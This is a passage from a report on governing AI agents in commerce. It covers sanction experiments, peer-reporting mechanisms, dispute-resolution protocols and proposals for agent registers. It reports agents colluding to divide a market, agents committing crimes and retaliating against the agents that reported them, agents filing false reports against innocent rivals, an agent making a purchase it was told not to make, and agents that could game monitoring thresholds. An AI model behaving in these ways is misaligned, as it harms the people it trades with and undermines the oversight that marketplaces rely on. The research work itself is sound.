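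Agents can also break rules when they have nothing to gain. *SCENE* (2026) tested six models in simulated group chats with local customs. Every model broke a custom of formal address more often than a custom of informal address, by 27 to 44 percentage points, apparently because it defaulted to a casual style. In a marketplace whose rules run against a model's habits, agents could therefore commit many breaches that fines were not designed to deter.

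### Two firms dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions that agents actually paid, unlike the fine in the toner test, which was only a sentence in a prompt. The experiment used a simulated market with two firms and two products.

A language model ran each firm. Every round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other had the opposite costs. The firms could not send each other messages, but they saw past prices and market shares and kept notes from round to round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

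The firms can earn more by dividing the market. The team set out to replicate a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was $100 minus half its total output. On those figures, if each firm chooses its best response to the other, both firms make both products, the price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that is cheaper for it to make, total output falls, the price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800.

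Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In one there were no rules against collusion. In another, each firm's prompt contained a written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that its decisions might be monitored. The third had a public rule graph, a file listing the positions a firm can be in and every permitted move between them. Its main path is:

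```
Active  →  Warning  →  Fined  →  Suspended
```

Other moves lead back to Active, so a firm can recover its standing. Three pieces of software apply the graph:

1. The Oracle looks for signs of collusion in the published quantities and market shares, such as a firm that keeps specialising in one product. It uses fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. When a firm crosses them, the Oracle opens a case.
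2. A decision procedure, written in the same public file, selects a move for that firm, for example from Warning to Fined.
3. The Controller checks that the graph allows this move from the firm's current position. It then applies the penalty and records the case, the evidence and the move in a permanent log.

Fines start at 35 per cent of the firm's profit for the round and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. After two rounds of good behaviour, a firm earns a credit that can reduce a fine. Before each decision, both firms read a notice giving their status, the penalties and how to recover. A firm that has not been suspended can still produce whatever it likes, because the Controller, unlike the governors in electronic institutions, does not block forbidden choices.

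On the figures above, the lowest fine would take $630 of a colluding firm's $1,800. The firm gains only $356 by dividing the market, so collusion becomes unprofitable if the Controller fines it in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations, three pairing a model with itself and three pairing different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The researchers scored every run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

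| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rule graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average collusion tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With the prohibition, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

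The Controller took action in all but nine of the 90 runs, even though the agents could read the graph. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. A marketplace that adopted this design would probably need to keep enforcing the rules.

It is less clear whether the fines themselves caused the improvement. Every round, firms also received advice in the notices to diversify and to avoid dividing the market. This advice was more specific than the written prohibition and was repeated more often. The main comparison did not include a regime with notices but no fines, so some of the improvement may have come from the advice.

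The scoring also misses some kinds of collusion. If both firms made equal amounts of both products but held back their output, they could charge a monopoly price and still score 0. The drop in profits doesn't rule this out, because the fines account for part of it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and stronger models than these three might be better at it.

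Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. They argue that training and instructions may fail when an agent is under pressure to reach a goal, so designers should arrange its surroundings to make compliance its best option. The market experiment supports this where a program can calculate a breach from published numbers, but it does not show whether the approach works when a breach depends on the meaning of a word like "cleaned".

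The two firms also could not leave for a market without fines. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained to reason step by step consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents using the older GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. If sellers' agents can choose where to trade, those most likely to break the rules may avoid a strict marketplace.

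### Sanctions that an agent ignored

Sanctions worked much less well in a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. Agents there could work, vote and make laws, but they could also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. The town had a police station, but reporting a crime there had no effect. In a version where xAI's Grok ran all ten agents, every agent was dead within four days.

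In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt this town, again with Grok agents, and ran it 79 times with different ways of enforcing the rules. In one version, software checked each action before it took effect and blocked crimes. It blocked 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs, and none succeeded. This is regimentation, so the result follows from the design, provided the software can recognise a crime.

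In other versions, crimes succeeded but victims could report them. When every action left a signed entry in a shared record, 92 per cent of reports led to proof, compared with 42 per cent when victims had to rely on witnesses. The greater chance of proof seemed to discourage some agents, and in four out of five matched pairs of runs, the run with the record had fewer crimes.

In one study, sanctions did not discourage the main offender. A single agent committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Half the time, a sanctioned agent committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. Offenders also began to attack the agents that had reported them.

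The difference probably arose from the agents' goals. The firms in the market had instructions to maximise profit, and fines reduced it. The main offender in the town had a prompt that pushed it towards crime, and punishment did not change the prompt. Raising the chance of detection from 42 to 92 per cent makes no difference to an agent if the sanction takes away nothing it is pursuing. A marketplace could still fine such an agent's principal, who can rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off, but the town's agents had no principals to fine.

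### False reports against competitors

The town's shared record made it easy to prove who had done what. A marketplace may have to rely on agents to report breaches that are harder to define, such as misleading advertising. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when competitors can report one another.

The researchers built three environments, in which agents advertised products on a social network, competed for users as chatbots, or shared a lake as fishing operators. Each had plain-English rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Half the agents were prone to break the rules. Some of these were instructed to win at all costs, and others used a model trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, which made it misbehave in unrelated settings too.

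Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run. In the advertising and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents reported innocent competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. Rule-abiding agents were removed almost as fast as the others. In the lake environment, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing leaves less for everyone, so the agents gained by reporting real offenders.

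Ye and Steinhardt tried several repairs. Having a small language model check each report helped in nearly every setting, but an agent whose false report failed the check could file another. They then tried removing any agent whose report failed. This worked well against agents instructed to abuse the reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one setting, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

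The most dependable mechanism gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

```
reliability  =  (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)
```

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check. A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. The system adds up the reliability of all agents that have reported a particular agent, and checks the accusation only when the total reaches 2/3. An agent with a record of false reports therefore cannot trigger a check on its own.

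If each false report adds 1 to the penalty, an agent can file one false report for every two true ones and keep its standing. Ye and Steinhardt made the penalty escalate, so the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. One false report then cuts a new agent's reliability to 1/3 instead of 1/2. An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones under the constant penalty before its reliability fell below 2/3, but only nine under the escalating one.

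When both removed rule-breakers at the same rate, the best mechanism wrongly removed rule-abiding agents half as often as the simple one. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, the simple mechanism scored between 0.74 and 3.14 across 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and the escalating one scored between 1.77 and 4.47.

These error rates were measured against the judgements of another language model, GPT-5 Mini, about which agents had broken the rules. A more expensive model agreed with those judgements about 81 to 89 per cent of the time, but both are language models and may share mistakes that this comparison would not reveal. The experiment also did not test whether an agent could learn to write posts that fool the model checking the reports.

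Like other reputations, these scores fail if an agent can return under a new name, which the simulations did not allow.

The accused agents could not defend themselves either. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on studies of human organisations to divide accountability into three phases: an agent gives an account of what it did, the other party questions it, and a judgement follows. Ye and Steinhardt's agents went straight to the judgement, and the firms in the market could read their notices but not contest them. A seller whose file was damaged on the way to the buyer would need the two earlier phases. Cranefield and Oren also point out that accountability can end in repair or compensation, whereas removing the seller from the marketplace would not give the German company its 300 missing records.

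### Replacing the minds and keeping the rules

A marketplace cannot control which model runs inside a trader's agent, so its guarantees need to hold for all of them. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement. Software there compares every attempted action with the actual state of the simulated world, then either accepts it into a permanent ledger or refuses it with a reason. The researchers specified five guarantees in advance:

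1. There is only one official history.
2. The software refuses every invalid action and gives a reason.
3. An agent that loses its memory can recover its duties from the ledger.
4. The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
5. It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The original inhabitants were conventional programs. The researchers disabled parts of their reasoning, shut them down mid-task, and replaced them all with a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also told the inhabitants about a batch of ore that did not exist. Inhabitants set to trust the source made roughly 900 attempts per run to act on this, while those set to distrust it made none. The software refused all 5,455 attempts, and all five guarantees held throughout.

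A possible objection is that the guarantees held because the researchers had programmed them in. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and still test whether they do under load. This is a fair answer for the refusals, which were tested with thousands of invalid attempts, but not for false claims of completion. The language model's 2,581 claims to have finished a duty were all true, so the fifth guarantee was never tested, as the researchers acknowledge. They also gave no agent a reason to look for a way around the rules, whereas a seller with $30 to gain would have one.

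The settlement also had a tribunal, and the experiments on it bear more directly on disputes. Saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and after a collapse the tribunal had to identify sabotage or leave the case unexplained. In the original version, it blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. In a revised version, each warning sign also recorded the reading it had replaced. The tribunal could then tell when a warning had appeared suddenly, which prompted it to examine the tool marks closely, and the number of cases in which it blamed an innocent inhabitant fell to four.

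When the researchers made the tool marks unreadable, the tribunal relied on inhabitants' beliefs and blamed innocents in 60 of 102 cases. A version that could not consult beliefs left all 102 cases unexplained. Beliefs became useful once the researchers added a truthful eyewitness. The simulation records what happened, so these error rates do not depend on a model's judgment.

For the data order, this suggests logging when each check ran and what it replaced, and letting the judge find that the cause of the bad records is unknown. A rule on the burden of proof could then determine who bears the $12 loss.

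### Evidence before the act

Another design requires evidence before an agent acts, rather than a judgment afterwards. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, compares it to a doctor prescribing a controlled drug. The prescription depends on a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate authority, so nobody needs to monitor the doctor's reasoning.

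An agent under this design can plan as it likes, but it cannot carry out certain high-risk actions by itself. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The agent tells a central hub what it intends to do. The hub returns a unique number for this action and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent asks an independent authority for each statement. The authority checks one fact and signs its answer together with the number and an expiry time.
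3. The hub verifies the signatures, numbers and expiry times, and applies a fixed rule to the facts. Unless the rule permits the action, the hub refuses it.
4. If the rule permits it, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a limited permission to do so, and records the decision.

In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new software. The hub requires signed statements that the tests passed, that at least two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious security flaws. The agent can deliver these statements but cannot forge them, because it doesn't have the authorities' signing keys.

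A marketplace could require similar statements before an agent places the $400 order, including one from the German company that the price is within the agent's limit. If the limit is $200, the order fails before anyone owes anything. Before payment, the marketplace could require the operator of the checking program to sign the count of 9,700. Requiring these statements goes further than using a governor, which has no access to facts held outside the marketplace.

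The signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true, so a faulty checking program would produce a properly signed wrong count. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted actions. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes both points and adds that collecting statements may be too burdensome for routine actions, which could rule out using the design for most $400 orders. The design has a working prototype with examples, but Salfeld-Nebgen reports no trial of how agents behave under it.

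### When the operator cheats

The market, reporting and settlement experiments each had a single operator that honestly ran the agents, the rules and the judge. In a real marketplace, the operator may also have its own agents trading there. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined this situation in their last study by dividing the town's agents among three organisations, one of which could host the system that checked everyone's actions.

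There were no crimes while the host was honest. When it cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The researchers then replaced the host with a shared record that each organisation checked for itself. The same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

The other organisations' agents failed to protect themselves from the dishonest host. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. Principals who rely on a marketplace would therefore have to monitor its operator themselves.

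Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the language for its rules. They registered their plans in advance and published their code and data, which reduces the risk of bias, but their agents could not attack the protocol. The organisations can check only rules that a program can decide, such as whether an agent had permission to act, but not whether a message is misleading. For the data order, a shared record could stop a dishonest marketplace from denying that the file had arrived, but the two companies would still need someone they both trusted to decide whether 97 per cent was close enough.

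## Dispute protocols for commerce between AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI agent prove to a seller that someone authorised it to buy. It does not provide a way to decide who is right when the purchase goes wrong. From October 2025, several companies proposed protocols for settling these disputes.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a principal authorised an agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Users who are present approve the finished order on a screen that no language model controls, while users who will be absent sign "open" mandates that contain limits. The agent later fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates with its own key, and the seller's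 software checks that they fall within the limits.

Suppose the German company signs open mandates for cleaned data costing up to $500, and its agent orders the 10,000 records for $400. Hashes link the mandates to the seller's signed checkout and to the receipts. When 300 records fail, anyone can confirm that the company authorised the order and what each side saw at the time. But none of these documents covers the condition of the file, and handling disputes is outside AP2's scope. The protocol is meant only to supply evidence to help payment networks work out who is liable.

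An article in Fortune shows how accurate records can still leave a dispute unresolved. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. A retailer that followed AP2 should have refused this order, because the user had signed no mandate to buy. But if the user had authorised a blue shirt and a greenish one arrived, the two sides could still disagree even though all the mandates were valid.

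### Kotecha's Agentic Dispute Protocol

The first of the new proposals standardised the messages that agents exchange during a dispute. Kotecha (2025), in *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, described a service that would handle the $400 order as follows:

1. The seller's agent files a claim for $400. It names the two companies, the contract and the agreement under which they accepted the service.
2. The service notifies the buyer's agent, which admits or denies each part of the claim and may make a counterclaim. If it doesn't reply, the service may rule against it by default, where the agreed rules allow this.
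3. Both agents submit evidence, such as the order and the checking program's report. Each item needs a hash, a timestamp and a signature.
4. A panel of people, AI systems or both decides the case.
5. The service issues the award twice, as a data file for programs and as a PDF for people.

The companies choose in advance how disputes will be settled. In expert determination, an expert establishes a fact and applies a formula, such as four cents for each record that passes. Kotecha's sample case is a $5,000 claim over response times above 200 milliseconds. The alternatives are binding arbitration, mediation, or a combination, such as an expert to count the bad records and an arbitrator to set the damages.

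Every step goes into a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the links after it. The log protects the parties from each other better than from the service, because either the party or the service may sign an entry. If the service signed every entry, it could leave one out and rebuild the chain, and only a party that had kept an earlier copy would notice.

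Kotecha's draft cites a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist. He presumably meant the Federal Arbitration Act and had replaced "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout. His instructions for the log also require a program to compute each entry's hash from a record that already contains that hash. This is impossible, so two developers might fix the problem differently and then fail to verify each other's logs.

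The draft has no rules for deciding cases, and Kotecha leaves the choice of judges to each service. He recommends mixed panels of people and AI systems, with published audits for bias. His illustrative list of judges includes a GPT-4 arbitrator with a fairness score of 0.91 and a human arbitrator with 0.94, but he does not define the score.

Kotecha works for Consulate and describes its service as the protocol's first production deployment, but he reports no decided cases. His draft was valid only until 17 April 2026.

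### Stone's split between proof and meaning

Stone's *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol* sets out who may file a dispute, who judges it, what it costs and how money is transferred. He published the first version in April 2026 and the second in September. He divides disputes on the principle that proof of what an agent did is not proof that it did what its principal wanted.

Code is meant to settle disputes about proof, such as a broken hash chain, an expired credential, timestamps in the wrong order, an order outside the mandate's limits, or a record that an outside data source contradicts. Arbitrators settle disputes about meaning, such as those over poor quality, an unclear specification, or goods that match the order but are useless to the buyer.

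The German company could not use the protocol, because this version covers only trade between businesses in the United States. Stone postponed cross-border cases and consumer cases, partly because of the payment and data-protection laws that would apply. If the buyer were a company in Ohio, a dispute would run like this:

1. Before trading, each company signs an Arbitration Mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A company may replace its mandate later, but not for orders already under way.
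2. The order contains acceptance criteria, which can be a named checking program or a note that a person must review the file. If the buyer does not object within the agreed period, 72 hours in Stone's example, the seller gets the money.
3. The buyer's agent notices the 300 bad records and sends a flag. The flag starts nothing by itself. The company, or a delegate it has appointed, must file the dispute and pay a fee, and the flag lapses after 72 hours.
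4. A program draws arbitrators at random from the pool, so neither side can choose them.
5. Both sides submit evidence, and the arbitrators decide to pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money.
6. The company holding the escrow carries out the ruling. The original proof stays on record, but software must follow the latest valid ruling.
7. Either side may appeal within 12 hours, or 48 hours in larger cases. Four of five new arbitrators must agree, and their decision is final.

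The rule about orders under way stops a company from changing its terms just before a complaint, a risk that Pitt and colleagues' jury protocol did not prevent. Another useful rule requires arbitrators to look up earlier rulings on similar orders and cite them or explain the difference. After enough cases, traders would know roughly what "cleaned" means.

Requiring a company to file also fits the law, since the company is the one that must pay. But an employee then has to read the flag and approve a complaint about $12, and a few minutes of the employee's time may cost more than that.

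The automatic half of the design is unfinished. Arbitrators must not hear disputes about proof, but nothing in the draft computes a verdict without an arbitrator. The only program in the draft that generates instructions for the escrow company copies the verdict from an arbitrator's signed ruling. It also checks for only one arbitrator's signature, so it cannot confirm whether the rest of the panel agreed.

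The dividing line is also oddly placed. Suppose the order names a checking program and a price per record, and both companies accept the count of 9,700. Simple arithmetic gives $388, but Stone classes a failed check as a "quality mismatch", which has to go to arbitrators.

The random draw has a smaller weakness. It uses a verifiable random function, in which someone with a secret key computes the result from the filing's hash and anyone can then check it. Stone does not specify who holds the key. A key holder who favoured the buyer could try different wordings of the complaint until one drew a friendly panel.

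In his worked example, a small business's agent books a $250 hotel stay in Portland, Maine, when the business wanted Portland, Oregon. The order had said only "Portland". The panel returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel's side $75. This may be unfair to the hotel, since the business's agent made the mistake and the hotel supplied what the agent had booked. The usual rule treats an agent's order as its principal's, so a court would probably have let the hotel keep the full price unless its terms allowed cancellation.

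### What a complaint would cost

Stone sets the filing fee at 10 per cent of the order, not of the sum in dispute. An order above $1,000 moves automatically from a panel of AI arbitrators to a panel of people. For two orders between American companies, each with 3 per cent of the records bad, the figures are:

| | $400 order | $3,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bad records | $12 | $90 |
| Judges | AI panel | Human panel |
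| Time allowed for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing fee | $40 | $300 |
| Arbitrators' pay, from the loser | $8 | $60 |
| Fee to appeal | $60 | $450 |

A buyer who wins gets the whole filing fee back. One who loses after producing new evidence forfeits half of it, and one who loses without new evidence forfeits all of it. On the $400 order, a buyer who claims $12 therefore gains $12 by winning and loses either $28 or $48, including the arbitrators' pay. Filing makes sense only if its chance of winning, p, satisfies:

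```
12p > 28(1 − p)     so  p > 70%     (with new evidence)
12p > 48(1 − p)     so  p > 80%     (without)
```

The thresholds are the same for the $3,000 order because every amount is 7.5 times as large. They should discourage weak complaints, and they also discourage inflated ones, since the business in the hotel example lost half its $25 fee for winning less than a full refund.

The human panel looks underpaid. Stone describes the original panel as three arbitrators who would share $60 for a case they must decide within a day. By comparison, the fee for a one-person panel in a domain name case is $1,500. Forfeited filing fees may add to the arbitrators' pool, but only when buyers lose.

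Stone also suggests capping each company's complaints at 0.5 per cent of its transactions over 30 days, to stop wealthy companies from harassing others. A buyer would need to place 200 orders in that time to complain once. If a seller saved $30 on each order by skipping the cleaning, and could face a complaint over at most one order in 200, it would take a penalty of more than $6,000 to deter it. The protocol provides for refunds but does not fine sellers.

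Stone's draft gives conflicting rules for what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline, so two developers who followed different parts of it would send the same $400 to different places. In the table, the buyer gets a refund, which on the $400 order would mean getting 9,700 good records for free. In the text, a late panel must not lead to an automatic ruling, and Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow while a new panel takes over. A refund is possible only if the parties agreed to it beforehand. The text's rule is better because the table's would let a dishonest buyer profit by flooding the arbitrators with work.

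### Drafts with company authors

Kotecha and Stone both published their protocols as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The task force develops many of the internet's technical standards, but publication as an Internet-Draft does not mean it has approved a document. It lists the September version as an individual draft, outside any of the streams through which a document can become a published standard (Stone).

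Each author also has a commercial interest. Consulate would run the dispute service in Kotecha's design. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the arbitrators in the first version of his design's pool, though other companies would hold the escrow. Stone acknowledges that one operator could come to dominate the pool and that the random draw would only reduce this risk.

Stone wants a 90-day trial before any general release, so his protocol was not ready for ordinary use in September. One of the trial's main aims is to find out whether buyers will write enough machine-readable checks. If fewer than 30 per cent of orders have adequate checks after 30 days, he would change the design. This is a sensible test, because almost any complaint about an order without checks would have to go to arbitrators.

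He also built the protocol on older parts of AP2. He puts the acceptance criteria in a "Cart Mandate", but version 0.2 of AP2 has a Checkout Mandate. This change may be easy, but a dispute protocol that depends on a fast-changing payment standard will need frequent updates.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the more modest Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. It is meant to preserve the terms of each deal so that a human court or arbitrator can apply them later, and it has no judge of its own. Google, IBM and Circle were among the founding contributors, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*.

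The seller puts a small file at a fixed place on its website, where any agent can look for it. In a preview of the specification, the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file needs only one field, the address of a document containing the seller's terms. A fuller version for the data order might look like this:

```
{
  "terms":               (address of the terms),
  "atrHash":             (hash of the terms),
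  "acceptanceRequired":  true,
  "disputeResolution": {
      "method":        "AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules",
      "jurisdiction":  "New York, USA"
  }
}
```

Sellers can choose among four levels:

| Level | What the seller publishes | What the parties can show later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | Only the copies they happened to save |
| 2 | A hash of the terms | Exactly which terms were on offer |
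| 3 | A requirement to sign | That someone with the buyer's key accepted those terms |
| 4 | Links to arbitration, returns or escrow | Where the parties agreed to take a complaint |

At level 2, the seller's offer includes the hash of the terms. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and stops if the two hashes differ. If they match, it saves the terms and pays, and the seller's receipt repeats the hash. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that examined the files released at launch, explains that this prevents a seller from changing the terms between the agent's first visit and the payment. If the seller later produces a document that promises only "about 10,000 records", its hash will not match the one on the receipt.

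A hash cannot be turned back into text, so at least one side has to keep the document. If the terms don't define "cleaned", the record will prove that the companies never agreed on a definition, but it won't supply one.

At level 3, the buyer's agent signs the hash together with the details of the deal and the time. In the example in *Appendix A* of the Legal Context Protocol, the buyer's policy lets the agent sign by itself for commitments under $10,000. The deal would commit the buyer to spending $25,000 over a year, so the software refers the decision to a person, who reads the terms before approving.

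This policy seems to have caused some confusion about what the protocol does. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts unfamiliar or high-value purchases until a person signs off, but the American Arbitration Association insists that it does not block or slow any deal. In the example, the buyer's own policy sets the limit. A company that sets no such limit gets no protection, and its agent could accept a harmful clause 12,000 times over a weekend, with every acceptance accurately recorded.

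### What the protocol leaves to people

The Legal Context Protocol's promoters have sometimes claimed more than it provides. A comparison in *The Problem* lists the protocol as offering both dispute resolution and escrow, and seven rival payment and identity protocols as offering neither. But according to *Level 4*, the specification's description of the top level, the protocol only links to such services and prescribes no method of enforcement. A seller can name an arbitration body in the file, but someone must still bring the case, pay the fees and make the loser comply.

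The legal value of level 1 is also uncertain. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Examples*, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has given affirmative consent, but the protocol's legal appendix, *Appendix E*, notes that no binding authority settles whether this commits the agent's principal. American courts have often refused to enforce online terms against people who had no real chance to notice them. A company whose agent downloaded and saved the terms would find it harder to argue that it had no such chance.

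The same appendix leaves questions about the agent's authority, consumer protection and enforcement abroad to existing law. The German company could still argue, for example, that it had limited its agent to $200. The protocol would give the judge better evidence on these questions, but the judge would still have to decide them.

The specification recognises that a dispute over a small order may cost more than it is worth, and suggests checking the goods before releasing payment when there are many cheap transactions. That suits the data order well, since a program can count the good records in seconds. The Legal Context Protocol's *Levels of Trust* is less helpful. It recommends the lowest level for cheap and frequent purchases, which would leave the German company with no proof of the terms beyond its own copy. Adding a hash takes almost no work, and an agent that places thousands of $400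 orders has good reason to demand one.

No one seems to have publicly reported using the protocol in a real dispute. Four Pillars doubts that adoption will come easily, because sellers do the work now and benefit only if a dispute arises later. Nothing penalises a seller that ignores the protocol. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which back some of the largest agent payment standards, were not founding contributors. Two of the existing standards already have a field for the address of the terms, and their developers could add a hash without adopting the new protocol. However, publishing one small file takes little effort, and similar conventions have spread across the web without anyone requiring them. Four Pillars discloses that it may have investments in projects it discusses, some of which could profit from the protocol's success.

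### Judging outside the ledger and paying on it

Other designers want the ruling to trigger the transfer of money automatically. In Accord, Schuh's design for the Solana blockchain, the smart contract holding the $400 receives an outside decision on whether 97 per cent is close enough, then acts on it.

An earlier draft of the Legal Context Protocol contained a module of this kind. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution* attaches a program on the ledger to the record of a deal. The program tracks a dispute through filing, evidence, review, hearing, ruling and enforcement, with one possible appeal. The evidence is kept off the ledger, but the ledger stores a hash of each item, the time, and the address that submitted it, so neither side can later replace a document without detection.

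The seller sets a threshold, such as $1,000, below which coded rules may decide the case automatically. The terms must disclose this. The parties must be able to take a dispute to people, for instance at the American Arbitration Association, if it is above the threshold or the code fails to settle it. Agents may file claims and submit evidence if their principals have authorised it, whereas Stone allows them only to raise a flag. Letting the agent file is more practical for a $12 complaint.

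A coded rule could turn a count of 9,700 into a payment of $388, but someone still has to supply the count. Unless the same system controls the money, the module can mark a ruling as "enforced" when no one has been paid. The published standard doesn't require this module, and a seller can reach the top level with an ordinary website.

Circle's scheme for mixed panels of AI and human jurors was still only a plan when EconoTimes reported it in 2026. Circle issues the digital dollar USDC and is well placed to enforce rulings on payments made through its own network. The quality of the rulings is harder to predict. In the Kleros test, old and new versions of a language model produced different rulings on some claims. A company that used AI jurors would therefore have to decide whether a software update mid-case entitled the loser to a new hearing.

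### The designs side by side

| Design | Source of rules | Judge | Remedy | Reach | Fallback to courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates | None | None; it supplies evidence | Purchases by agents that use it | Payment networks' procedures, then courts |
| Kotecha | The parties' agreement and the service's rules | People, AI systems or both | An award, which a smart contract may carry out | Parties that accepted the service | Courts, if the loser does not pay |
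| Stone | Checks in the order and the Arbitration Mandate | Code for proof; AI panel up to $1,000, people above | Release, refund or split of the escrow | US businesses only | Courts decide whether the mandate is valid |
| Legal Context Protocol | The terms of the deal | Whoever the terms name | Whatever that judge orders | Any seller with a website | Human courts and arbitrators do all the judging |
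| Agent Legal Context | The terms and coded rules | Code below a threshold, people above | A ruling recorded on the ledger | Deals recorded on the ledger | Disputes can go to an arbitration body |
| Schuh's Accord | Code the parties agreed to | Jurors, not the contract | The contract moves the money it holds | Assets on Solana | Courts, for any other money |
| Circle's plan | Not settled | AI and human jurors | Release of the payment, or not | Payments through Circle | Not settled |

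The German and Delaware companies could combine some of these designs. AP2 would show that the German company had authorised the order, and the Legal Context Protocol would show which terms applied. If those terms sent disputes to a service like Consulate's, the companies could choose expert determination and avoid the argument over whether a program may be an arbitrator. They would still want the $400 in escrow, so the seller would not have to sue in Germany for its $388.

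## Proposals to tie agents' rules to state law, 2025 to 2026

The dispute protocols bind only the companies that sign them, and a company that signs under a false name or shuts down after losing can escape a ruling. Some lawyers and economists therefore want governments to provide part of the system, starting with a public register that links every agent to someone accountable for it.

### The case for a register

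Hadfield and Koh (2025) make this case in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for an economics handbook. Markets depend on property, contract and company law, which lawmakers wrote for humans. Even identity is partly a legal invention. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. A modern firm has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and this makes others more willing to deal with it. AI agents have no equivalent legal identity.

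Hadfield and Koh also call for "digital institutions that can structure and adjudicate transactions for AI agents". They don't design one, and they leave open how much of this work private bodies should do. Merchants policed one another privately long before the modern regulatory state, by keeping records of each other's conduct and forming clubs that could exclude cheats.

The simplest register would tie each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything the agent does. Hadfield and Koh see this as difficult because the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and because a principal is normally liable only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Both limits are hard to apply to an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million", so lawmakers would probably need new liability rules.

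A register also needs a policy on old offences. If the seller's agent once delivered 300 bad records by accident, a permanent mark would warn later buyers. But in some economic models, keeping records for a long time can do harm, for example by sending too much trade to a few agents with long, favourable records. In another model, where traders can tamper with their records, cooperation always breaks down among those that stay in the market for a long time.

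*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reviews several registration schemes before proposing its own. The European Union already makes providers of high-risk AI systems register them before sale, but the register probably leaves out most agents and does not record what a particular agent may do. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed three levels of registration. The lowest gives an agent an identifier. The middle level records its function, its deployer and the data it may use, in return for some legal protection. The highest adds an agreed procedure for disputes and a bond, which would serve the same purpose as a marketplace deposit.

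### One order under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would also check an agent's actions before it takes them. They report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed way to verify what a customer authorised or who is liable for a mistake.

The order for 10,000 records would go through AULA roughly like this:

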